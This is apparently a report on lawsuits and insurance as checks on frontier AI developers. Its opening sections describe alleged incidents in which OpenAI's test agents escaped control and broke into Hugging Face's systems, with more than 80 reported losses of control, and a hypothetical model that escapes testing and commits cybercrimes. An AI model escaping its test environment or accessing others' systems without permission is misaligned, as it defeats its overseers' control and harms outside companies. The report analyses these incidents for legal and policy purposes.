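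California itself sued on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta's claims are much broader than LASST's and concern how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

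OpenAI's ignorance of the attack could help its defense against LASST, which has to show that the company acted knowingly. But Bonta can use the same ignorance as evidence that OpenAI was not watching its agents properly.

The state also alleges that this was one incident among many. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed. Bonta does not claim that every incident caused damage outside the company.

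This figure became public because a state can demand information before it sues. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. Bonta says the company replied with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the state could also seek those records through discovery, and a judge could order OpenAI to hand them over.

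Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Among other things, he alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. He also claims that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. The state wants orders requiring OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices and return any money it obtained improperly, and wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay $2,500 per violation.

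The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control once for each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have counted individual communications before, in a case over misleading marketing of pelvic implants that left Johnson & Johnson with a $302 million penalty.

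Public nuisance is a more speculative claim. It originally covered problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, and American courts disagree about how far to extend it. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the sale of opioids. California's courts have been more receptive, and held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes. But that case lasted from 2000, when local governments sued, until 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million.

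*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Pusateri's reply that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. If other laboratories do have the same problem, an order against OpenAI alone would probably leave much of the danger in place, though OpenAI's testing could still be unlawful.

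### Which suits changed anything

The dates help to separate changes that a lawsuit may have caused from those that came first.

| Dispute | System involved | Harm | First lawsuit | Main change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer's death | Character.AI, public since September 2022 | February 2024 | October 2024 | No open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 |
| Raine's death | GPT-4o, released May 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
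| Pirated books | Claude, released March 2023 | 2021–2022 | August 2024 | Buying printed books, 2024, before the suit |
| Hugging Face attack | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | July 2026 | September 2026 | Stricter isolation and monitoring, announced August 2026 |

Only the suits over the two deaths came before the main change. Both changes protected young users of a product already on sale, and they required the developers to give up fairly little. Parental controls don't slow the training of the next model, and a general-purpose developer can restrict teenagers' use without losing its business customers. Character.AI gave up more, since young people were an important part of its audience.

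Developers can release new models before a court rules on harm linked to an earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Raine's death but before his parents sued, and kept GPT-4o available to some ChatGPT users until February 2026. Judge Conway's ruling in the Setzer case came 15 months after Setzer's death. A court that takes this long can still address a design choice that companies repeat across models, such as making a chatbot flattering, but it is much less useful against a danger specific to one training run.

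OpenAI announced its new testing safeguards a month before LASST sued and almost three months before California did. It may have expected lawsuits, but it also had to repair a security failure and was facing questions from 15 states.

The strongest sign that a lawsuit has affected training comes from Florida. After the state asked for an injunction in September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models and said it would not resume without additional safeguards, according to a spokesperson quoted by Reuters and cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Florida's request may not have caused the pause, because the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI its own reasons to stop and federal regulators were also investigating.

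A pause of this kind can also help a company in court, because a judge has less reason to issue an urgent order against something the company has already stopped doing. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, but if a judge had ordered this one, OpenAI would have to satisfy the judge before ending it.

### Orders to stop

Managers who disobey an injunction risk fines and even jail for contempt of court. The plaintiffs of autumn 2026 asked for very different orders.

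| Plaintiff and date of request | Main legal claim | Order requested |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 28 September | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards, and no ChatGPT for minors |
| LASST, 29 September | Unauthorised computer access | No knowing access to other people's computers without permission |
| Some of the eight states, 14 October | Breach of consumer-protection law | Limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values |
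| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No further development or release of new models by five companies |
| California, 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | An end to the alleged unlawful practices and removal of the nuisance |

LASST's request would be the easiest for a judge to grant, because it mostly repeats existing law. It would add the threat of contempt. But it forbids only knowing access, and according to OpenAI, nobody at the company knew about the access in July. An order requiring specific precautions, such as a sealed test environment and constant human monitoring, would do more to prevent another attack.

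Florida's request goes further, since it would affect whether a model is built at all. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes it as an attempt to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. To get a temporary injunction, a state normally has to show that it will probably win the case and that the order would serve the public interest. Judges also try to fit the order to the violation. Florida's case is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users and what OpenAI told them, so OpenAI can argue that a ban on developing new models would go far beyond the alleged violation. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT fits the claims much better.

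Someone would have to enforce any court order about training. A judge can't tell whether a sandbox is secure or a model is aligned, and AI researchers disagree about how to test alignment. Courts have dealt with similar problems in prisons and large companies by appointing an expert monitor who reports to the judge. Such a monitor could inspect a developer's work without needing its permission, which few outside evaluators can do. The arrangement would still depend on one judge's understanding of a fast-moving technology, and an appeals court could suspend it at any time.

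An injunction binds the defendants and those acting with them, so a pause forced on OpenAI alone could let its competitors overtake it. The nonprofits try to avoid this by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division together. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Developers in other countries, including China, would be free to continue.

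A court order could also solve a legal problem for companies that want to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division are being sued for moving too fast. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back what they produce. If a judge orders each company to slow down, they can comply without making such an agreement.

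The nonprofits' request is the least likely to succeed in full. They call five practices unlawful, including using AI to improve itself and trying to build superintelligence. No statute expressly bans either of these, so a judge would have to find them unlawful under general rules about unfair business practices and nuisance, and then shut down the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies. Much of the nonprofits' evidence consists of executives' statements, such as Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Using such statements in court may discourage executives from speaking about dangers they see in the future.

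### Who can sue before anyone is hurt

American courts generally hear only plaintiffs with a real stake in the dispute, a requirement called standing. In federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered or imminently face an injury caused by the defendant's conduct. This rule prevents most people who fear a catastrophe from suing, because the danger is uncertain and they share it with everybody else.

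In 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole or some other phenomenon that would destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough for standing. AI plaintiffs have stronger evidence, since agents have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, in one case exposing five datasets, but this doesn't show that human extinction is imminent.

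State courts set their own rules on who can sue, which is one reason to file there. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time responding to a business practice that threatens its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

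Both nonprofit suits rely on this idea. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the Hugging Face attack. The four organisations behind the November suit say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threats from advancing AI. OpenAI and the other defendants can answer that such groups warn people about dangerous technology anyway. LASST can at least point to one attack and the work that followed it, while the four organisations have to connect their spending to each of five companies and to models that don't yet exist.

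People directly harmed have the clearest right to sue, but they may not want to. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that the group went ahead because Hugging Face was taking no action, which he attributed to "structural reasons". A company that hosts other developers' models has an interest in staying on good terms with them. Victims can also settle privately, as the families suing Character.AI did, and the public may then learn little about what went wrong.

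Attorneys general avoid most of these problems. They can sue on behalf of the public under consumer-protection and nuisance laws without having lost anything, and they can demand documents before suing. This makes them the most credible plaintiffs in a case about a risk that has not yet injured anyone. But most are elected and have limited budgets, and they choose their cases partly by what voters care about. Nine states have sued OpenAI over children's safety, while only California has built its case around the testing of unreleased models.

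Courts have stopped a feared technology before it caused any harm. In 1984 a federal judge blocked University of California scientists from field-testing genetically engineered bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. The judge found that the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without first doing the proper environmental study that federal law required. The environmental campaigners who sued therefore did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. An appeals court upheld the order in 1985, and the scientists ran the experiment in 1987. Companies need no comparable federal approval to train an AI model, so plaintiffs in 2026 can't point to a missing study and have to persuade a judge that the development itself is unlawful.

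## How insurers can reduce danger, and when they have

A company that causes an accident may wait years to learn what it owes, but an insured company pays for the danger every year through its premium, whether or not anything goes wrong. The insurer also has a reason to prevent accidents, because it will have to cover the damage. Some scholars conclude that insurers can regulate dangerous businesses better than governments do. Others reply that insurers mostly offset the carelessness that insurance encourages.

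### What an insurer can do

An insurer first decides whether to offer cover. A refusal can stop an activity when a third party requires insurance, as ports did with oil tankers and mortgage lenders do with houses. A company that is free to operate without insurance can ignore the refusal.

If the insurer accepts the customer, it sets a price using a detailed application, sometimes a site survey, and claims data pooled with other insurers. It can charge careful customers less and change the price as their records change. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue wrote a well-known defence of insurers as regulators, *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they compare such premiums to a tax on danger. A government has to decide whether every building needs sprinklers, while an insurer can offer a discount and let each owner decide whether sprinklers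 are worth the cost.

Insurers can also pay for safety that benefits other people. LoJack is a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. It discourages thieves from stealing cars in general, so much of the benefit goes to other drivers, and a car owner has too little reason to buy one. An insurer that covers many of those drivers gains when fewer of their cars are stolen. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often took 20 percent off the premium for a car with LoJack.

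A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of any loss, so the customer has some reason to be careful even if the insurer never inspects. An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of the policy, or exclude losses that it thinks the customer should prevent. Trout recounts that before 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the new date, insurers excluded the resulting losses and pressed customers to fix their systems.

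Some insurers inspect and advise. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. Insurers of manufacturers review product designs and warnings. Trout cites a study of American drivers in which those who agreed to let an insurer monitor their driving were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer once the monitoring began.

After a loss, the insurer investigates the claim and may refuse to pay if the customer lied in the application or broke the policy's conditions. Insurers can therefore accept most applications without checking every answer, because customers know they could lose their cover for giving a false one. An unscrupulous insurer can abuse this power by asking vague questions and disputing the answers after an accident, though courts can punish insurers for acting in bad faith.

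Insurers also pay for research and lobby governments. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, lists both among the regular activities of liability insurers. Besides the crash tests and the campaign for airbags, American insurers have funded a laboratory that tests buildings against artificial hurricanes, fires and hail to find out which construction methods work best.

Ben-Shahar and Logue give two main reasons for insurers to want less danger, even though danger is why people buy insurance. An insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce risk can charge less than its rivals and win their customers. And once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every loss that doesn't happen. Some scholars suspect insurers of preserving risks to protect future demand, but others dispute this.

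### Why cover can make a firm less careful

Moral hazard, the drop in care when someone else bears the loss, works against all these tools. The net effect of insurance on safety is therefore

net effect = harm the insurer prevents − harm moral hazard adds

and the comparison is with what the company would have done without insurance. A positive result means that insurance has made the activity safer.

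Suppose a company has a $1 billion policy against an accident that would do $1 billion of damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The insurer would pay an average of $20 million a year. A precaution that costs the company $3 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent and save the insurer an average of $10 million a year.

Since the insurer would pay for the whole accident, the company has no financial reason to spend the $3 million. But the insurer can offer to cut the premium by $5 million if the company spends it. The company would then be $2 million better off and the insurer $5 million better off.

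The deal works only if the insurer can verify that the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise the company can accept the discount and do nothing, leaving the insurer with $5 million less in premiums and the same $20 million in expected claims. An insurer that foresees this won't offer the discount, so the company doesn't take a precaution that would save more than three times its cost.

Verification makes the discount possible, but whether insurance improves safety also depends on how careful the company would have been without cover. The table shows the average harm per year for two companies, assuming that courts always hold them liable.

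| Company's assets | Uninsured | Insured, precaution not verifiable | Insured, precaution verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |

The richer company would take the precaution without insurance, because it would save $10 million a year in expected damages. If it buys cover from an insurer that can't verify precautions, it stops taking the precaution, and the net effect of insurance is minus $10 million. If the insurer can verify them, the company takes the precaution as it would have without insurance, so the net effect is zero.

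The poorer company can lose at most $200 million. The precaution would save it only $2 million a year, so without insurance the company declines it. If an insurer can verify the precaution, the company takes it, for a net gain of $10 million. This is the only one of the four insured cases in which insurance makes anyone safer.

The poorer company has little reason to buy the policy. Without insurance, the accident costs it $4 million a year on average, while a premium covering the insurer's expected claims would be at least $10 million. Trout concludes that somebody has to require such companies to carry insurance.

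Deductibles can help when the insurer can't see what its customer does. If the richer company had to pay the first $400 million of the damage, the precaution would save it $4 million a year, so it would choose to spend the $3 million. With a $100 million deductible, the precaution would save it only $1 million a year, which is less than it costs.

### Are insurers regulators or damage controllers?

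Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often know more than governments and have better reasons to use what they know. Government inspectors see a small sample of what companies do, and nobody pays them according to results. Courts see only the evidence the two sides bring. An insurer that misjudges a danger loses money, and one that keeps doing so goes out of business. Ben-Shahar and Logue don't claim this always works, and they accept that an insurer's interests sometimes differ from society's.

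Workplace injury insurance is one of Ben-Shahar and Logue's best examples of insurers reducing danger. American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and required them to carry insurance. Insurers charged more to employers with bad safety records, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this improved safety, especially at larger firms. Trout adds that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, while insurers were using inspectors and engineers to reduce injuries. It is hard to say how much of the improvement insurers produced, because factories changed in many other ways over those years, and making employers pay would have encouraged some care even without insurers.

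Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that the case for insurers as regulators is far too optimistic. They accept that insurers inspect customers and reward precautions, but argue that these measures nearly always limit the extra losses that insurance would otherwise cause, and rarely reduce losses below what they would be without insurance. They expect most companies to resemble the richer one in the table.

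They also disagree with Ben-Shahar and Logue that competition encourages insurers to reduce danger, and see it as an obstacle. Suppose the insurer in the example had spent $12 million on research to discover the precaution. It gains $5 million a year from the discovery, so it needs more than two years to recover the cost. A rival that learned of the precaution for free could win the company's business in the second year by offering an $8 million discount. Insurers that expect this will do less research.

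Abraham and Schwarcz also don't give insurers credit for deductibles, because a company that pays the first $400 million itself is careful due to its lack of insurance for that part of the loss. Trout thinks they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests.

The sceptics can cite fields in which insurers have done little to reduce harm. One study in Trout's survey of the research found that insurers of company directors often fail to take steps that would limit corporate misconduct. Another found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly taught them how to avoid lawsuits and gave less attention to improving workplaces. A liability insurer can reduce its payouts either by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove.

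Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers can fail, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. The two pairs disagree about how often insurers succeed, and so about whether a government can rely on insurers to control a danger.

### When insurance should work, according to Trout

Trout tries to settle the question by working out when insurers succeed in reducing danger. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit if governments and developers relied more on insurance, although Trout states that it didn't fund the research. The resulting framework leaves plenty of room for insurers to fail. In it, Trout asks how careless companies would be without insurance and whether an insurer could make them more careful.

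Insurance adds little when other pressures already make companies careful. Customers may go elsewhere if a product injures its buyers, and companies learn from small, frequent accidents. These pressures are weaker when the victims are bystanders, who have no business to withdraw, or when the danger is a catastrophe the company may never have experienced. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that harm people who aren't customers. Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large accidents such as oil spills tended to reduce the danger.

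Trout's example of such a disaster in AI, published in December 2025, is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The attack on Hugging Face seven months later was much less destructive, but it also began with a test of an unreleased model and harmed another company.

Frontier developers might neglect such dangers even if they could pay for the damage. A start-up that worries more about running out of money than about a future lawsuit has a reason to cut its spending on safety. There may also be a "winner's curse". The highest bidder at an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, and the developer most willing to race ahead may similarly be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout thinks an experienced insurer would be more cautious, partly because the law requires it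 to hold capital against large losses.

Trout finds that insurers price poorly understood dangers fairly well once they have noticed them, but suffer badly from those they never considered. Life insurers, for example, had thought about pandemics before Covid-19, but insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not expected such long lockdowns.

Whether an insurer can improve a company's behaviour depends partly on the size of the policy. Halving a 2 percent annual risk of a full payout saves the insurer an average of $10 million a year on a $1 billion policy, but only $100,000 on a $10 million policy, which wouldn't pay for much expert inspection. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million.

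The type of insurer also matters. Specialists learn more about one danger, as nuclear insurers with permanent engineering staff have done. Trout is especially hopeful about mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to press careless members to improve and to share the cost of safety research. A single insurer for the whole industry would also have no rivals to copy its discoveries.

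An insurance monopoly has a drawback under negligence law, however. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep that standard low, because a higher one would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits. Trout thinks strict liability works better with insurance, both for this reason and because it leaves less to dispute in court.

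### Steam boilers

American steam boilers exploded about once every four days in the 1850s. The worst disaster, on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,800 people. Factory owners tended to regard explosions as a normal cost of business, according to a company history published by Munich Re. In 1857 young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a club to discuss scientific questions, including why boilers exploded. According to the insurer HSB, they came up with the idea of selling insurance together with inspections. The idea led to HSB's founding in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

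Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reproduces an early report to the company's directors on one month's work. Inspectors made 180 visits and looked at 332 boilers. They carried out 261 external examinations and 84 internal ones, and tested 18 boilers under hydraulic pressure. In a hydraulic test, the inspector fills the boiler with water at high pressure, so that a weak boiler leaks instead of exploding.

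By 1915 boiler inspectors were finding many defects, including 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale. These deposits keep water from cooling the metal, which can then overheat and fail. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an early paper for actuaries, reports that inspection reduced claims as a share of premiums. It warns that an insurer that tried to save much on inspections risked claims rising by far more than it saved.

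This is good evidence that inspectors found dangerous boilers and that the insurer profited from finding them, but weaker evidence of how many explosions they prevented. The claims figures cover only insured boilers, and because nobody randomly assigned insurance to factories, the insured owners may have been more careful than others. Explosions also remained a serious problem for decades. One at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905 and helped persuade the state to adopt legal rules for boilers. Engineers later wrote a national code.

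Boilers were well suited to this kind of insurance. An inspector could see or measure many defects, and the owner could usually fix them by cleaning, repairing or replacing the boiler. The insurer saw thousands of similar machines and could learn which faults led to explosions. Owners also had a reason to cooperate, since an explosion would wreck their own factories.

### Underground fuel tanks

The evidence on fuel tanks is more rigorous because American states chose different ways to insure them. Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak. Owners could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per incident or join a state programme with similar cover, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research.

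Michigan switched from a state programme to private insurance in the 1990s. Illinois and Indiana continued to rely on the state, according to the R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*. Researchers could therefore compare outcomes in Michigan with those in states that hadn't switched.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used 14 years of data on individual facilities to estimate that ending the state programme and moving to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. In one state, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage, or roughly $130,000 per leak.

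The improvement came from private insurers' pricing, which gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. An owner who pays the same for cover whatever the tank's condition has little reason to replace an old one before it fails.

A related study, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), explains why other policies had disappointed. Fines after a leak don't deter a small company that can escape them through bankruptcy, and rules that require safer tanks don't work well if the government has too few inspectors to enforce them. An insurer, by contrast, collects its premium before any leak and has its own reason to find out about the tank.

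These results only partly support Ben-Shahar and Logue. The main comparison, between private insurance and a state programme that also paid for cleanups, shows that insurance priced by risk can be much safer than insurance that isn't. It doesn't show how either compares with no insurance, which is the comparison that matters to Abraham and Schwarcz. Still, many tank owners were small companies that, like the poorer company in the example, couldn't have paid for a serious leak, so the net effect was probably positive for them.

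### Cyber insurance

Insurance against computer crime has a less encouraging record. The market grew after California passed the first American data breach law in 2002. The law required companies to tell people when somebody had stolen their personal information, and many of those people sued. A 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that a breach cost a company an average of $1.07 million in legal expenses, compared with $990,000 for detection and investigation and $170,000 for notifying victims.

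In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. It hoped insurers would do for computers what they had done for buildings, by learning from claims which protections worked, rewarding customers for using them, and updating their requirements every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but did little to strengthen security. Schwarcz also wrote the earlier critique with Abraham. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, which can't show whether a protection works. A company might truthfully report using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

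Since insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, most based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry. Two banks of the same size might pay similar premiums even if one was much easier to hack. Insurers would then not offer the discount in the example, so an insured bank would gain little from spending more on security.

Competition made the problem worse. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers wanted a quick application, so an insurer that insisted on thorough testing risked losing business. Insurers also learned less from claims than the government had hoped, partly because the lawyers they supplied worried about later lawsuits and sometimes didn't want a record of which protections had been in place.

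Attackers also changed their methods, a problem that boiler insurers don't face. A criminal who finds one route blocked tries another. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they had expected over ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff mainly describe how insurers set prices and collect information. They don't offer a quantitative comparison like the one for fuel tanks, so insured companies may have improved more than similar uninsured companies. But if premiums barely reflect security, insurance probably didn't cause much improvement.

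Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, sometimes with help from the large cloud companies that host those systems. They have also agreed on some protections to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. But CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, and finds that it did so without developing adequate means of verification.

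Trout also replies that even crude prices can reduce danger somewhat. If premiums rise with the size of a company's operations, the company has a reason to do less of whatever is dangerous, even if doing it more safely wouldn't lower its premiums. Trout takes the profitability of cyber insurance as a sign that insurers estimate the overall danger fairly well.

Profits show that insurers charge enough to cover claims, which they can do whether or not their customers are safe. Crude prices also might not reflect the greatest dangers from AI. A premium based on sales would rise when a developer released a model to millions of customers, but not if the developer used a more dangerous model only inside the company.

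### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The three cases suggest what an insurer needs in order to make its customers safer.

| Condition | Steam boilers | Fuel tanks | Cyber insurance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a strong reason to insure | Yes, to protect its own factory | Yes, because of a federal rule | Often, because of lawsuits | Weak for the richest developers |
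| The insurer can see the danger | Yes | Mostly | Poorly at first, better now | Only with the developer's help |
| People know which precautions work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Past accidents are a good guide to future ones | Yes | Yes | Often not | No |
| Each policy is large enough to justify expert inspection | Yes, as inspections were cheap | Yes, for simple checks | Only for large customers | Yes, if insurers offer large policies |

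Frontier AI's clearest advantage is that it has only a few developers, each of which could need a very large policy. In the example, the insurer could spend some of the $5 million a year it had left after the discount on specialists to test models and check the company's safeguards. Trout notes that testing an AI system by attacking it is quite cheap, while nobody can safely test a nuclear power plant by trying to cause an accident.

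Tests help only if they reveal the danger. An insurer can check whether a developer has isolated its test computers from the internet, limited employees' access to a model, or hired people to monitor it around the clock. These precautions might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and an insurer could reasonably make cover depend on them. Verifying that a model has no hidden aims is much harder, because AI researchers don't agree on how to do so.

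Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because there are so few developers and their models change so quickly. An insurer would instead have to estimate risk from how accidents could happen, as insurers already do when they model hurricanes and terrorist attacks.

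CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, that judged generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three and raised concerns on five more. CSIS regards the lack of information as the most basic failure, because insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether promised controls exist. A developer's own insurer could learn more if its contract gave it access to internal models, test results and incident records.

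The developer would have to want the insurance enough to agree to the insurer's conditions. Weil and Arnold warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. The richest developers could also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it covers. Trout argues that a captive isn't independent enough to act as a real check. If an outside insurer demanded a delay in training, a developer with a captive could turn down the policy.

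## What insurers are doing about AI now

By late 2026 insurers had taken on a lot of AI risk by accident and were trying to get rid of it. Many had permission to exclude AI risk from ordinary business policies. A few sold policies designed to cover it, mostly to companies that use AI or build products with it. Frontier developers could buy some cover, but far less than the lawsuits against them might cost.

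### How AI got into policies that never mention it

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure people or damage property, whatever the cause, unless the policy excludes that cause. Insurers call cover for a risk that the policy neither mentions nor excludes "silent cover". For example, if a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and the customer ends up in hospital, a policy that doesn't mention chatbots would probably pay, just as it would if a waiter had made the mistake.

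Insurers also wrote most of their policies for professional errors and cyberattacks before generative AI became common, so the premiums take little account of it. In a July 2026 report cited by CSIS, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC sells an alternative to it, so it benefits from a high figure. But Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, had also concluded in February that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks.

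Customers also can't be sure that a policy that doesn't mention AI will cover losses it causes. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. After the attack on Hugging Face, a review with contributions from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for what an AI agent does on its own.

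### Writing AI out

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk. The office prepared three exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to their policies from January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI, mostly using this wording. In July, Verisk confirmed it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

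Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation is enough to trigger it. Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor and sues, alleging among other things that the shop's AI scheduling software had left no cleaner on duty. Berkley could refuse to pay even if the software had worked perfectly. Other insurers still cover AI claims but cap payouts at a small part of the policy's usual maximum.

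State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to an April 2026 report in the technology news site The Information, cited by CSIS. That figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, asked for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Commissioners check that insurers can pay their claims and treat customers properly, but they generally let insurers choose their own risks, so approving an exclusion doesn't mean that a commissioner thinks AI is uninsurable. CSIS expects the effect of the exclusions to appear as businesses renew their policies.

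The Geneva Association has published a chart, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, showing which AI risks business insurance still covers. It compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of insurance, giving 112 combinations. Insurers exclude 90 of these, offer limited cover for 9 and offer ordinary cover for 13. The number of exclusions overstates the gap in cover, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Injuries caused by defective AI, privacy breaches and discrimination by hiring software can all still be insured under at least one type of policy, but some other AI risks are excluded from all eight.

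### Why insurers are wary

The total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, though the number started low. The size of a typical claim is hard to guess. CSIS points out that one kind of failure, an AI system confidently producing false information, cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars in one case and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google in another.

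Insurers worry even more that many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 of them and will rarely see more than 130, so it can plan to pay roughly $100 million. Now suppose that all the businesses use the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing for everyone. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. If it collects $100 million a year in premiums and the bad year comes early, the premiums won't cover the claims.

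Some safety measures also make the danger harder for insurers to judge. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, so most insurers couldn't examine it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public tests had left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer could give its own insurer access, but that wouldn't help the insurers of others whom the model might be used to attack.

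### How much insurance the developers have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that another person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need if it lost several multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

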